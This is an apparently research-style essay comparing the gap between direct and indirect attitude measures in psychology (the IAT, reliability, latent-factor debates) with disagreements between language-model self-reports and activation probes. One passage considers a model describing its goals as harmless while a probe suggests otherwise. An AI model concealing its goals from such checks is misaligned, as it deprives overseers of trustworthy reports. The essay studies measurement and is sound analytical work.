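# Implicit and explicit attitude measures as an analogy for disagreement between probes and self-reports in language models

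## Measuring attitudes in people and goals in language models

In psychology, an attitude is a positive or negative evaluation of an object, a person or a group. Psychologists can measure an attitude directly, by asking people to report it on a rating scale, for example, or indirectly, by inferring it from how people perform another task, such as sorting words at speed. The best-known indirect measure is the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which Anthony Greenwald, Debbie McGhee and Jordan Schwartz published in 1998. Scores from direct and indirect measures often correlate weakly, even when both concern the same attitude in the same people, and psychologists still dispute why.

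Self-reports and probes of language models sometimes disagree in a similar way. A self-report is a model's answer when researchers ask about its states, preferences or goals. A probe is a simple classifier or regression trained to estimate a property of the model from its internal activations. Psychologists call a disagreement between two measures meant to capture the same thing a dissociation.

People's self-reported racial attitudes can differ from their results on the IAT, a sorting task. Morehouse, Swaroop and Pan (2025) report in *Rethinking LLM Bias Probing Using Lessons from the Social Sciences* that 62% of White respondents say they like White and Black people equally. But the race version of the IAT typically shows a preference for White people over Black people, as Greenwald, Nosek and Banaji noted in *Understanding and Using the Implicit Association Test* (2003).

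In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) had eight language models hold ten-turn conversations with a simulated user. At every turn, they computed probe scores for the model's wellbeing, interest and focus, and separately asked the model to rate the same states from 0 to 9. Over the ten turns, the average probe scores fell by 0.33 to 0.63 standard deviations, while the average ratings rose by as much as 0.86 of a point. Taken alone, the two measures would support opposite conclusions about whether the models were growing happier and more interested.

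In both cases, a researcher has two scores with the same label and must decide what explains the gap between them. The person or model may have two evaluations, or may have one that at least one of the measures captures badly. Alternatively, the two procedures may trigger different kinds of processing. For language models, the explanation matters most when the scores concern goals. A goal here is a disposition to favour some outcomes over others that helps explain the model's behaviour across situations. If a model describes its goals as harmless and a probe suggests otherwise, its developers need to know which to believe, or whether both could be right about different things. Martorell and Bianchi studied moods, and other researchers have built probes for preferences between tasks. Neither moods nor these preferences are quite goals, though a stable preference comes close.

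### The Implicit Association Test

A participant in an IAT sorts words and pictures, one at a time, by pressing a left or right key. Greenwald and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a test about the 2000 US presidential election. The test has seven blocks, and its items are images of George Bush, images of Al Gore, pleasant words and unpleasant words.

| Block | Trials | Left key | Right key |
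|---|---|---|---|
| 1, practice | 20 | Bush | Gore |
| 2, practice | 20 | Pleasant words | Unpleasant words |
| 3, practice | 20 | Pleasant words and Bush | Unpleasant words and Gore |
| 4, test | 40 | Pleasant words and Bush | Unpleasant words and Gore |
| 5, practice | 20 | Gore | Bush |
| 6, practice | 20 | Pleasant words and Gore | Unpleasant words and Bush |
| 7, test | 40 | Pleasant words and Gore | Unpleasant words and Bush |

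Participants learn the keys in blocks 1 and 2. In blocks 3 and 4, pictures and words alternate, and Bush shares a key with the pleasant words. Block 5 swaps the candidates' keys, so Gore shares a key with the pleasant words in blocks 6 and 7. Someone who associates Bush with pleasant things should find blocks 6 and 7 harder than blocks 3 and 4, and so respond more slowly in them. Someone who associates Gore with pleasant things should show the reverse. Half the participants get the two pairings in the opposite order, because the order itself affects speed.

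The obvious score is the difference between the average response times under the two pairings, in milliseconds. The trouble is that slow responders tend to show larger differences whatever they think of the candidates. Greenwald and colleagues therefore proposed a score, D, that divides the difference by the variability of the participant's own response times:

D = (average time under one pairing − average time under the other) / standard deviation of all the times under both pairings

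Suppose a participant averages 700 milliseconds in block 4 and 850 in block 7, with a standard deviation of 200 within each block. The standard deviation of all 80 times together is slightly larger because the two averages differ. It is √(200² + 75²), or about 214, where 75 is the distance from each block's average to the overall average. Dividing the 150-millisecond difference between the averages by 214 gives about 0.7 for the test blocks. Suppose the practice blocks, 3 and 6, give 0.5 in the same way. D is the average of the two quotients, 0.6, and its positive sign means here that she associates Bush with pleasantness more than she does Gore. The full procedure also adds a time penalty for errors.

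Accounts of the IAT sometimes call the divisor a pooled standard deviation, which is slightly misleading. The pooled standard deviation in Cohen's d, a common measure of effect size, covers only the spread within each block. Dividing by it would give 150/200, or 0.75, for the test blocks above. D's divisor is the standard deviation of all the times together, which limits D to between −2 and 2. With no spread within the blocks, this divisor would be half the difference between the averages, and any spread within them makes it larger.

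There is evidence that the division works. In *The Implicit Association Test's D Measure Can Minimize a Cognitive Skill Confound*, Cai, Sriram and colleagues reanalysed data in which a millisecond score had correlated substantially with general response speed, and found that the D score removed this confound.

Greenwald and colleagues chose D, the standard IAT score, by testing candidate formulas on data from a public website. One of their two main criteria was a high correlation with self-reports. They knew this criterion assumed that the strength of an association contributes to both the IAT score and the self-report, and they explained it with height and weight. Weight depends partly on height, so height measured to the nearest half inch should correlate better with weight than height measured to the nearest half foot. The reasoning is sound if the assumption holds. But choosing D this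 way means that the standard scoring favours whatever the IAT shares with self-report, and a psychologist who thought the two measured unrelated things would have no reason to adopt the criterion.

### Priming tasks and rating scales

Evaluative priming is older than the IAT. Olson and Fazio, in *Implicit and Explicit Measures of Attitudes*, describe a version in which participants believe the study is about word meaning. They first judge adjectives such as "likable" and "disgusting" as good or bad, as quickly as they can, which gives the researchers baseline times. Next they look at a series of faces and pick them out in a recognition test, which makes the faces seem part of a memory exercise. In the last phase, a Black or a White face appears before each adjective. If Black faces speed up judgements of negative adjectives more than White faces do, and judgements of positive adjectives less,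 the researchers infer a negative evaluation of Black people. The size of this pattern is the participant's score.

The Affect Misattribution Procedure, which Keith Payne and colleagues introduced in 2005, does not use response times. Participants who do not read Chinese see a picture for less than a tenth of a second, followed by a Chinese character, and judge whether the character is more or less pleasant than average. The experimenter warns them not to let the picture influence their judgment, but it tends to do so anyway. The score measures how much more often they call the characters pleasant after one kind of picture than after another.

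Direct measures are simpler. A researcher might ask people to rate their preference on a scale from 1 (strongly prefer White people) to 7 (strongly prefer Black people). On the website that supplied Greenwald and colleagues with their data, visitors could answer one such comparative question and then rate each group separately on a "thermometer", which had 11 points for most of the tests. The researchers subtracted one thermometer rating from the other, put the difference and the comparative answer on a common scale, and averaged them. They used the difference because an IAT score is always relative, and only a relative self-report is a fair match for it. An IAT preference for Bush over Gore, for example, may come from liking Bush or from disliking Gore. Other scales measure the attitude through opinions. On the Modern Racism Scale, for example, people agree or disagree with seven statements,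 including one that Black people have recently got more economically than they deserve.

### Probes and steering in language models

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each token has a vector of activations, the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. In a large model this vector, written h, has several thousand entries. To build a probe, a researcher runs many texts through the model, records h at a chosen layer and token, labels each text, and looks for a direction in activation space along which the labels vary.

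Researchers can find the direction by regression, fitting a score w·h + b, where w is a list of weights, one for each entry of h, and b is a constant. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) used this method on Google's Gemma-3-27B in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They had the model choose which of two tasks to complete, over many pairs drawn from a pool of 6,000 tasks. From these choices they calculated a utility for each task, a number that is higher the more consistently the model picks that task over others. They then fitted w and b on 4,000 of the tasks to predict the utilities, with a penalty to keep the weights small. On tasks not used in the fitting, the predicted and measured utilities correlated at about 0.87. When the labels are yes or no, researchers often use logistic regression, which turns the same kind of score into a probability.

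The other common way is to subtract averages. Martorell and Bianchi had each model answer 20 to 24 neutral questions twice, once when told to be happy and once when told to be sad. They averaged the activations over each set of answers and subtracted the sad average from the happy one. If h had only two entries, and the happy answers averaged (3, 1) and the sad ones (1, 2), the direction would be (2, −1). A new answer with activations (2, 1) would score 2×2 − 1×1 = 3, between the 5 of the average happy answer and the 0 of the average sad one. Martorell and Bianchi also divided each entry of the difference by its variance, because in some models a few entries are so much larger than the rest that they would otherwise dominate the result.

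A probe may pick up information in the activations that has no effect on what the model does. Researchers usually check for this by steering, which means adding a multiple of the probe's direction to the residual stream while the model is running and seeing how the output changes. Gilg and colleagues added their preference direction to the tokens of one task in a pair and subtracted it from the tokens of the other. At a strength of only 6% of the typical size of the activations, Gemma chose the boosted task with a probability of about 0.99, which fell to about 0.01 when the sign was reversed. A random direction of the same size had no effect. On a larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B, the probe predicted choices even better, at about 0.94, but steering along its direction did not change choices by a comparable amount. A probe can therefore predict choices well without finding a direction that the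 model uses, or at least one that this kind of steering can use to change its choices.

Psychologists have no close equivalent to this. They can try to change an attitude with arguments or by repeatedly pairing an object with pleasant things, but they cannot add an evaluation to someone's thinking mid-sentence without changing the conversation.

### Self-reports from a language model

To get a self-report, a researcher adds a question to the conversation and records the answer, which may be free text, a yes or no, or a number. Martorell and Bianchi asked each model to rate how happy it was "right now" and to reply with only a digit. They asked the question in a copy of the conversation, so later turns did not include the question or the rating.

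The digit that a model prints is a coarse measure, since the same digit tends to come up again and again. But a language model computes a probability for every possible next token before it prints one, and a researcher can use all of those probabilities. The rating then becomes an expected value:

r = 0·p(0) + 1·p(1) + … + 9·p(9)

where p(i) is the probability of the digit i, rescaled so that the ten digits add up to 1. In one of their conversations, about moving to a new city with few possessions, the model printed a 5 while its expected rating was 5.29. A model that gave probability 0.10 to the digit 4, 0.60 to 5, 0.21 to 6 and 0.09 to 7 would get exactly that figure. The finer score also turned out to be more informative. For wellbeing, its correlation with the probe at the moment of answering was 0.44, against 0.31 for the digit that the model printed.

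That comparison uses the probe reading taken after the question. A researcher can also take the reading earlier, over the model's last ordinary response, as in the falling scores described at the start, and this choice greatly affects how well the two measures agree. Steering gives some evidence that the measures are at least connected. When Martorell and Bianchi steered the models along a probe's direction, the matching rating moved the expected way in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state. So the ratings depend partly on something the probes also pick up, and a complete lack of connection cannot explain the opposite trends.

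### Four meanings of "implicit"

The word "implicit" has caused so much confusion in research on human attitudes that it needs some care before anyone applies it to language models. The natural usage there would be to call the probe score the model's implicit state and the rating its explicit state.

Psychologists have used the word "implicit" in at least four senses. It can describe a procedure in which the researcher never asks people for their evaluation. It can describe an automatic mental process, one that runs quickly, without intention, or despite efforts to stop it. It can describe an unconscious state, which people cannot find by introspection; Greenwald and Banaji defined implicit attitudes in roughly this way in 1995. And it can describe a separate attitude that a person stores alongside the one they report.

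An attitude can easily be implicit in one of these senses but not in another. The election IAT is an indirect procedure, but a committed Gore voter who takes it will probably show a preference for Gore that he is fully conscious of. IAT scores and self-reports correlated quite strongly on that test. Olson and Fazio mention the smoker who craves a cigarette merely on seeing one. The reaction is automatic, but the smoker can easily report it, and explaining it doesn't require a second, secret attitude to cigarettes. Even careful definitions tend to mix the senses. Morehouse and colleagues define implicit bias as relatively automatic and uncontrollable bias that indirect measures capture, which combines a claim about a process with a claim about a procedure.

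In a 2003 review, Russell Fazio and Michael Olson advised psychologists to apply the word "implicit" to measures and not to attitudes, because participants in an indirect test do not have to report an attitude but may still know that they have it. The advice was sensible but did not settle the matter, because "implicit measure" still suggested that the measure detected something automatic or hidden. Olivier Corneille and Mandy Hütter reviewed the literature again in 2020 and found that researchers were using "implicit" to mean indirect, automatic or associative, and sometimes a mixture of these. They recommended that the field stop using the word. "Direct" and "indirect" avoid most of the confusion because they describe only what the researcher does. "Implicit attitude" and "explicit attitude" then remain as names for two supposed constructs whose existence psychologists still dispute.

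Morehouse and colleagues come to a similar view about language models. They doubt that the distinction between implicit and explicit bias applies to models, for two reasons. First, some research suggests that people's implicit associations reflect the beliefs of the surrounding society, while their explicit ones are more their own. There is no obvious way to make that division in a model trained on text from enormous numbers of people. Second, implicit and explicit bias differ in how far people can control them, but a model may have similar control over both kinds of answer. If it avoids bias in some answers and shows it in others, the cause may simply be which answers its developers trained it to avoid. Morehouse and colleagues still think it is useful to separate direct tests from indirect ones, since a model may decline to say which race it prefers and still produce biased pairings of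 words.

### What corresponds to what

With that vocabulary, the analogy between people and models is easy to set out.

| | In people | In language models |
|---|---|---|
| Direct measure | Rating scale | Self-report |
| Indirect measure | IAT, evaluative priming, Affect Misattribution Procedure | Probe |
| Raw data of the indirect measure | Response times or judgements | Activations |
| How the data become a score | A fixed formula, such as D | Weights fitted to labels |
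| Intervention | Persuasion, conditioning | Steering |

The fourth row contains the first serious flaw in the analogy. An IAT score summarises behaviour, namely how much more slowly a participant pressed keys in some blocks than in others. The formula that turns those times into a score has no adjustable weights and is the same for every participant and topic. Critics argue about what the slower responses mean, but the difference in speed does not depend on who does the scoring.

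A probe is a decoder with thousands of weights, which the researcher fits so that its output matches labels the researcher picked. Martorell and Bianchi's wellbeing score measures how closely the activations behind a piece of text resemble those behind text the model wrote when instructed to be happy. They concede that this may be nearer to expressed feeling than to any state that exists apart from the conversation. If they had labelled the texts by whether the model was succeeding at its task, they would probably have found a different direction, and they could have called it wellbeing with about as much justification. The fall in wellbeing over ten turns might then have looked different or not appeared at all.

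The choice of labels also partly determines what a probe can disagree with. Gilg and colleagues took their labels from the model's choices, so their probe primarily estimates what the model would choose. If it conflicted with what the model said about its preferences, the conflict might only reflect a mismatch between what the model says and what it picks. A probe fitted to self-reports would agree with them by construction, at least on prompts like those used to train it. An IAT's agreement with self-reports is not built in like this, or not to the same degree. Greenwald and colleagues used correlations with self-report to help choose their scoring formula, but they were choosing among a handful of rules, and none of these rules could have made the age test and the election test correlate equally well with what people said.

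The closest human counterpart to a probe is probably a classifier trained on brain scans, and the closest counterpart to the IAT in a language model is a behavioural test that doesn't use the activations. Morehouse and colleagues describe one such test, the LLM Implicit Bias task, in which a researcher gives a model a list of words and has it pair each of them with, say, a man's name or a woman's. (They also call such tests "probes", a wider use of the word than the one in this comparison.) Still, much of the worry about models concerns activations and self-reports, and there researchers face the same kind of inference problem as psychologists. They have a direct measure and an indirect one, but no third measure that everyone accepts as the truth.

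Psychologists have interpreted the difference between people's scores on direct and indirect attitude measures in three main ways. The first is that each person has a single attitude, and the scores differ because of measurement error or because people adjust what they report. The second is that a person can store two attitudes to the same object, one of which shows up in indirect measures and the other in direct ones. The third is that the difference comes from two kinds of mental process, quick association and considered judgement, which need not draw on separate stores.

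## How weakly the human measures correlate, and how much of that is measurement error

If people have one attitude to each object and the only problem is measurement error, direct and indirect scores should agree closely once researchers correct for that error. Correcting for random error raises the correlation but usually leaves it far below 1. Researchers disagree about what explains the remaining gap, and some have reached opposite conclusions from the same data.

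### The size of the correlation

When Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz introduced the IAT in 1998, they mostly found low correlations between its scores and self-reports, and took this as a sign that the two measured different constructs. Their experiments were small. The first had 32 participants and covered flowers, insects, musical instruments and weapons. The second had 32 students of Korean or Japanese background and covered attitudes to those two groups. The third, which introduced the race IAT, had 26 participants.

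Ulrich Schimmack, a psychologist who criticises the IAT on his blog, Replication Index, argues in *The Implicit Association Test at Age 21* (2019) that the correlations could not show this. The IAT was the only indirect measure in the experiments, so a low correlation could equally mean that it was a poor measure of the attitude that people reported. One result even pointed the other way. In the second experiment, the IAT correlated at .59 on average with a thermometer rating, while the thermometer correlated at only .43 with another kind of self-report. If self-reports measured one attitude and the IAT another, the two self-reports should have agreed better with each other than with the IAT. (With 32 participants, though, the difference between .59 and .43 could easily be chance.)

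Psychologists had argued over similar correlations before. In 1969 Allan Wicker reviewed studies of attitudes and behaviour, found correlations of .30 or less between the two, and concluded that there was little evidence that people had stable attitudes. By contrast, Hofmann, Gschwendner and colleagues (2005), in *What Moderates Implicit–Explicit Consistency?*, point out that early researchers on implicit attitudes welcomed weak correlations, because strong ones would have made the new measures redundant.

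*A Meta-Analysis on the Correlation Between the Implicit Association Test…* (Hofmann, Gawronski and colleagues, 2005) gives the best-known estimate, a mean correlation of .24 between the IAT and self-reports on the same topic across 126 studies. An earlier report of the same meta-analysis, with 81 studies, also found about .24. The square of .24 is about .06, so the two measures share about 6% of their variance.

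Identifiable differences between the studies accounted for roughly half of the variation in their correlations. The correlation was higher when people gave their self-reports more spontaneously and when the two measures matched more closely in content, for example when both asked for a comparison of the same two groups. Hofmann, Gawronski and colleagues also considered motivated bias in self-reports as a possible cause of low correlations, but their summary of the results does not list social desirability as a moderator.

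Nosek, in *Moderators of the Relationship Between Implicit and Explicit Evaluation* (2005), measured attitudes to 57 pairs of objects in one large sample. The average correlation between the implicit and explicit measures was .36, and 52 of the correlations were significantly positive. They ranged from −.05 for men and women to .70 for the two sides of the abortion debate. Hofmann and colleagues suggest two reasons in their review why this average is higher than the meta-analysis's. Nosek's self-reports matched his IATs better, and researchers may have preferred to study topics on which they expected the measures to disagree.

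Nosek predicted that four factors would affect the correlation, and all four did. He expected the measures to agree less on topics where people worry about how their answers look. He expected them to agree more when the attitude is strong, for example because people think about the topic often, and when people believe their view differs from the norm. He also expected more agreement when liking one side implies disliking the other. Supporters of gun control usually oppose gun rights, but liking men does not imply disliking women. This difference may help explain why abortion and gender are at opposite ends of his range.

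The highest correlation in this literature is .86, between self-reports and the IAT on Bush and Gore in the 2000 election. Greenwald, Nosek and Banaji reported it, according to Hofmann and colleagues' review. That figure is hard to explain if the two kinds of measure tap unrelated attitudes, but if they tap the same attitude, the −.05 still needs an explanation.

### What random error does to a correlation

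Suppose each score is the sum of a true score and a random error. The errors spread the scores out but are uncorrelated with the other measure. The two measures therefore have the same covariance as their true scores, but larger standard deviations. A correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, so random error shrinks it, an effect psychologists call attenuation.

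The amount of shrinkage depends on each measure's reliability, the share of its variance that is not random error:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

If an indirect measure has a reliability of .5 and a direct measure has a reliability of .8, an observed correlation of .24 between them would correspond to a true correlation of about .38 (.24 divided by the square root of .5 × .8, which is about .63). Random error would have reduced the correlation by more than a third. This example only illustrates the arithmetic and should not be applied to the meta-analysis, where the mean of .24 is already corrected, according to the review.

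The formula also implies that reliabilities of .5 and .8 would limit the observed correlation to about .63, even if the two measures had exactly the same true scores. Random error alone could explain a correlation of .24 between two measures of one attitude if both had reliabilities of about .24, but then about three-quarters of the variance in each measure's scores would be noise. Self-report scales are far more reliable than that, and so is the IAT, on most estimates.

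Measurement error makes a raw correlation of .86 hard to get. Even with a perfectly reliable self-report, an IAT with a reliability of .78 would be expected to correlate with it at no more than √.78, or about .88. The election figure of .86 therefore either comes from unusually reliable measures or has already been corrected for error. Nosek's .70 for abortion is probably a fairer guide to how well raw scores can agree.

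### How reliable the IAT is

Researchers usually estimate reliability in one of two ways. Internal consistency is how well the parts of a test agree on a single occasion. Retest reliability is the correlation between the same people's scores on different occasions. For the IAT, internal consistency is typically about .80, but retest correlations are often only about .5.

In *Implicit Attitude Measures*, Cunningham, Preacher and Banaji (2001) gave the race IAT to 93 students at Ohio State University four times, two weeks apart. Internal consistency averaged .78, while correlations between occasions ranged from .16 to .50 and averaged about .32. These correlations are on the low side, and the sample was small. The study also predates the D score, so it used plain differences in milliseconds.

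Cunningham and colleagues give two reasons for the noise within a session. Response times fluctuate from trial to trial, and the IAT score is the difference between two highly correlated averages, since a person who is fast under one pairing tends to be fast under the other. Subtracting one average from the other removes much of what was consistent about the person and leaves the noise.

Retest correlations are lower still because real change between sessions also lowers them. Someone who has just watched a film about the civil rights movement might react to the faces differently than she did two weeks earlier, so her scores would differ even on a test with no random error. Cunningham and colleagues used a statistical model to separate real change from random error. After removing the error, they found that 46% of the remaining variance in IAT scores was stable across sessions. Multiplying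 .78 by .46 gives an expected retest correlation of .36, close to the average they observed.

The right reliability to put into the formula depends on the question. A researcher who gives both measures on the same day, and wants to know whether they pick up the same evaluation at that moment, should use internal consistency. Retest reliability is more suitable if the question is about a lasting attitude. The choice makes a noticeable difference to the earlier illustration, if the direct measure's reliability stays at .8:

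| Reliability of the indirect measure | Source of the figure | Corrected value of an observed .24 |
|---|---|---|
| .80 | Typical internal consistency of the IAT | .30 |
| .50 | Typical retest correlation of the IAT | .38 |
| .32 | Average retest correlation in Cunningham and colleagues' sample | .47 |

Nosek found a correlation of .70 between implicit and explicit attitudes toward abortion. If the IAT's reliability were .5 and the self-report's .8, the observed correlation could be at most .63. At least on that topic, the IAT must have been more reliable within a session than its usual retest correlation suggests.

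The wide range of correlations across topics is also hard to explain by random error alone. If both measures always reflected the same attitude, the measures of attitudes to men and women would need near-zero reliability to produce a near-zero correlation. Some of the range could arise because people differ more in their attitudes on some topics than on others, since a test with the same amount of noise is less reliable where people feel much the same. But the spread of attitudes would have to differ extremely between topics to produce the whole range.

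A high retest correlation does not guarantee a good measure. In Cunningham and colleagues' study, scores on the Modern Racism Scale, the only direct measure, correlated at about .80 between sessions. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that people may answer consistently because they believe in being consistent. Someone who remembers disagreeing with a statement two weeks earlier can disagree with it again even if their attitude has changed.

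### Low correlations and gaps in level

A low correlation means that people who score high on one measure do not reliably score high on the other. It does not measure whether the average scores differ. Suppose three people rate their preference for White people over Black people as 0, 1 and 2, and an indirect measure on the same scale gives them 2, 3 and 4. The correlation is perfect, but everyone scores two points higher on the indirect measure. If the indirect scores were 0.5, 2 and 0.5, the averages would be identical and the correlation would be zero.

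Cunningham and colleagues found that implicit and explicit measures differed in average level and correlated imperfectly, and they called both findings a "dissociation". Their students took 744 milliseconds on average when White faces shared a key with bad words and 613 when they shared one with good words, a large difference in favour of White people. They averaged 2.78 on the six-point Modern Racism Scale, where the midpoint is 3.5 and lower scores mean less prejudice. As a group, they disagreed with prejudiced statements but were slower to pair Black faces with good words. This difference in level would exist even if the students who were slowest on the IAT also scored highest on the questionnaire.

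Random error cannot explain a gap between the measures' average levels, because it pushes some scores up and others down, leaving the average unchanged in a large enough sample. A defender of the single attitude therefore needs a systematic bias in one or both measures to explain the gap. People might shade their answers on the questionnaire, or something in the IAT might favour White faces for reasons unrelated to race. In *Who is who in social psychology?* (2026), Schimmack raises the possibility that people associate the colour white with good things and the colour black with bad ones, and that the race IAT partly measures this association. A bias that was the same for everyone would shift the average without affecting the correlation.

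It is also unclear whether there is a gap, because the scales are so different. An IAT score of zero means equal speed under both pairings. The midpoint of the Modern Racism Scale means that a person neither agrees nor disagrees with a set of statements about politics and society. Someone with no racial preference would not necessarily score zero on the IAT and 3.5, or any other particular number, on the Modern Racism Scale. The finding that most White respondents say they like both groups equally is easier to compare with the IAT, but it also describes the level of reported preference, not its correlation with IAT scores.

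Average scores can agree well across topics even when individual scores agree poorly within each topic. In a study of seven pairs of objects, Nosek and Frederick Smyth found that the average IAT scores and average self-reports for the seven pairs correlated at .86. People on average preferred flowers to insects on both measures, for example. Schimmack takes this correlation as support for a single attitude, because there would be no reason for two unrelated attitudes to produce the same ordering. But two separate attitudes could also produce the same ordering if people formed both from similar experiences, and almost any theory would predict that people like flowers more than insects.

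### One factor or two

Psychologists have tried to estimate how much of the weak correlation is due to measurement error by using latent-variable models. A latent variable, or factor, is a quantity that researchers infer from what several measures have in common. A measure's loading on a factor is its correlation with that factor, at least in the simplest models. Because random errors in different measures are unrelated, the factor contains none of them, and the correlation between two factors is already corrected for attenuation.

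If the indirect measures share one factor, the direct measures share another, and the two factors correlate well below 1, the reason could be that there are two attitudes, or that similar procedures produce similar scores. For example, skill at switching between rules could help the same people on two versions of the IAT, whatever they think of the groups in them. This effect of procedure is called method variance, and unlike random error, it does not disappear when a researcher extracts a factor. Researchers therefore have to specify in their models which measures it might affect, and most of the dispute is about how they have done this.

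In the first important case, Cunningham and colleagues gave students three indirect measures: the standard IAT, evaluative priming, and a version of the IAT that required answers within a narrow window of time and counted errors instead of speed. The raw correlations between the three measures averaged only .19. When they used the four sessions to build a factor for each measure, the average correlation between the factors was .63. They then placed a general implicit-attitude factor above the three. It correlated at .45 with the Modern Racism Scale factor, significantly less than the indirect measures correlated with each other. They concluded that implicit and explicit attitudes were related but distinct.

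Schimmack fitted a different model to the published correlations. It had one attitude factor, on which all four measures loaded directly, plus extra links between scores from the same measure on different occasions. Researchers judge such models partly by comparing chi-square with the model's degrees of freedom. Chi-square grows as the model's predicted correlations depart from the observed ones. Researchers also use the comparative fit index (CFI), where 1 is best. In Schimmack's analysis, the original model had a chi-square of 112 with 100 degrees of freedom, and his final model had 107 with 94. Both had a CFI of .977.

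So the data hardly favour either model, and the two give nearly the same result for the Modern Racism Scale. Scores on the scale correlated at about .80 between sessions, so a single score should correlate at about √.80, or .89, with the scale's own factor. In the original model, that factor correlates at .45 with the implicit-attitude factor, so a single score should correlate with the implicit-attitude factor at about .89 × .45, or .40. In Schimmack's model, the scale's average loading on the single attitude factor is also .40.

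The models differ in how they account for the rest of the questionnaire score, the large part that is stable over time but unrelated to the indirect measures. Cunningham and colleagues interpret it as explicit attitude, while Schimmack interprets it as method variance specific to the Modern Racism Scale. Because that scale infers the attitude from opinions, some of the stable part could well be political opinion and not an evaluation of Black people, but nobody can separate the two with only one direct measure in the study. Another weakness of Schimmack's model is that he adjusted it as he went along. For example, he included a method factor for the IAT in the first three sessions but not the fourth because that fitted better. With 93 people, such small improvements in fit may not hold up in new data.

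Nosek and Smyth (2007) used a design that looks better suited to the question. Their 287 participants each took seven IATs, one for each of seven pairs of objects, and gave self-reports on the same topics. Having many topics allowed Nosek and Smyth to remove influences common to every IAT, such as skill at switching between rules. A model with two correlated factors per topic, one implicit and one explicit, fitted better than a model with one factor per topic.

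Nosek and Smyth's model could not remove influences confined to a single IAT. They had only one IAT per topic, so they split each test into parts, called parcels, and used these as separate measures. Parcels allow a correction for random error. But if the insect pictures in one IAT were slightly harder to recognise, and this slowed some people more than others, every parcel of that test would share the effect, and the model would count it as part of people's implicit attitude to insects. Schimmack objects that parcels are not independent measures of an attitude, and that a fair test needs several different indirect measures of each attitude.

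Yoav Bar-Anan and Michelangelo Vianello came closer to that in 2018, with 24,015 participants and seven indirect measures of attitudes to race, politics and the self. They again found that a model with two related constructs fitted better than a model with one. Their measures included evaluative priming and the Affect Misattribution Procedure, which work quite differently from the IAT. But several of the others were closely related to the IAT, so some of the correlation among the measures could still have come from similar procedures.

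Schimmack concludes from his reanalyses of such studies that a model with one construct fits at least as well as a model with two. He also concludes that the IAT's validity varies by topic, and rates it high for political orientation, moderate for racial bias and low for self-esteem. On this view, Nosek's correlations vary widely because the IAT works better on some topics than on others, and the low correlations do not require a second attitude. This is possible, but it does not explain why the same procedure would work so much better for politics than for self-esteem.

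### The data from the adversarial collaboration

In December 2025 Schimmack turned to a new and much larger study of racial attitudes, *On the relationship between indirect measures of Black versus White racial attitudes and discriminatory outcomes* (Axt, Connor and colleagues, 2026). It was an adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagree design the research together, and Vianello was among them. The participants, 2,114 White Americans, completed four indirect measures, four self-report measures and four laboratory tasks meant to reveal discrimination. In the published model, the implicit and explicit factors correlated at .41.

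That number depends largely on the two IATs, the standard race IAT and a single-category version with only Black faces. Replication Index's *Is the Implicit Association Test Too Big To Fail?* reports loadings on the implicit factor of about .08 for evaluative priming and .25 for the Affect Misattribution Procedure. The factor therefore explained less than 1% of the variance in evaluative priming and about 6% in the Affect Misattribution Procedure. It mostly reflected what the two IATs had in common.

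The model assumed that the two IATs had only implicit attitude in common, although their procedures are nearly identical. Yet it allowed two pairs of self-report measures to share something besides explicit attitude. The psychologist Tommaso Feraco printed the model's code in *On the predictive power of implicit measures of ratial attitudes* (2025).

If two IATs correlate partly because they share a procedure, treating their whole correlation as shared attitude underestimates how strongly that attitude correlates with self-report. In an invented example, two IATs correlate at .40 with each other, and each correlates at .20 with a perfectly reliable self-report. If the IATs share only attitude, each must have a loading of √.40, or .63, on the implicit factor, and the factor's correlation with the self-report is .20/.63, or about .32. If .30 of the .40 comes from the shared procedure, only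 .10 is left for attitude. The loading then drops to √.10, or .32, and the factor's correlation with the self-report rises to .20/.32, or about .63. The observed correlations are the same in both cases, so researchers can't tell from them how much of the .40 comes from attitude. To find out, they need other indirect measures that work well and use a different procedure.

Schimmack fitted several alternatives to Axt and colleagues' data, some in that post and some in *Willful Incompetence* (2025), a few days later:

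| What the model assumes | Result |
|---|---|
| The two IATs share only implicit attitude (the published model) | Implicit and explicit factors correlate at .41 |
| The standard IAT and the Affect Misattribution Procedure are equally valid | The factors correlate at about .74, with a 95% interval from .56 to .92 |
| Correlations with behaviour help to separate attitude from what only the IATs share | The factors correlate at about .8 |
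| All twelve measures, including the behavioural tasks, reflect one factor | Poor fit: chi-square 331 with 54 degrees of freedom, CFI .914 |
| The same, but three pairs of similar measures, including the two IATs, can share something extra | Good fit: chi-square 70 with 51 degrees of freedom, CFI .994 |

Schimmack uses the behavioural results to defend the assumption that the IAT and the Affect Misattribution Procedure are equally valid. If the IAT were a much purer measure of racial attitudes, it should predict discrimination better, but its correlations with the four tasks were .03, .14, .05 and .11, compared with .06, .19, .04 and .12 for the Affect Misattribution Procedure. This counts against the published loadings, but it is not strong evidence that the two measures are equally valid, because all the correlations are very small and Axt and colleagues report that the behavioural measures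 had weak internal reliability.

On balance, Schimmack is right about the .41 estimate. It depends on an assumption that is implausible for two such similar tests, and it is probably too low. His case for a single attitude is less convincing. The interval around his .74 has an upper limit of .92, which is below 1, so even his own estimate supports two highly correlated factors over one. The single-factor model fits well partly because it includes a separate link between the two IATs. That link would absorb method variance, but it would just as readily absorb any implicit attitude that only the IATs measure.

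If these models are right, the IAT is a poor measure of any one person's bias. In *Willful Incompetence*, Schimmack puts the correlation between an IAT score and the underlying bias at about .3, and infers that roughly 65% of people with above-average bias would also score above average. For normally distributed scores, the figure is closer to 60%, compared with 50% from guessing.

Axt and colleagues had another reason to distinguish the two kinds of measure. The indirect measures explained about 2.5% of the variance in discrimination beyond what self-reports explained, although self-reports explained far more, about 45%. If both measured the same thing, one might expect the weaker measure to add nothing.

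That expectation is mistaken, as Feraco shows. He simulated 1,000 people whose behaviour depended on a single attitude, and generated two noisy measures of that attitude for each person. When he used both measures to predict the behaviour, both had significant effects, with coefficients of .19 and .10. Two imperfect measures of one thing predict better together than either does alone, because each captures some of what the other misses. Axt and colleagues used factors, which removes the random error, but a factor that still contains method variance can have the same problem.

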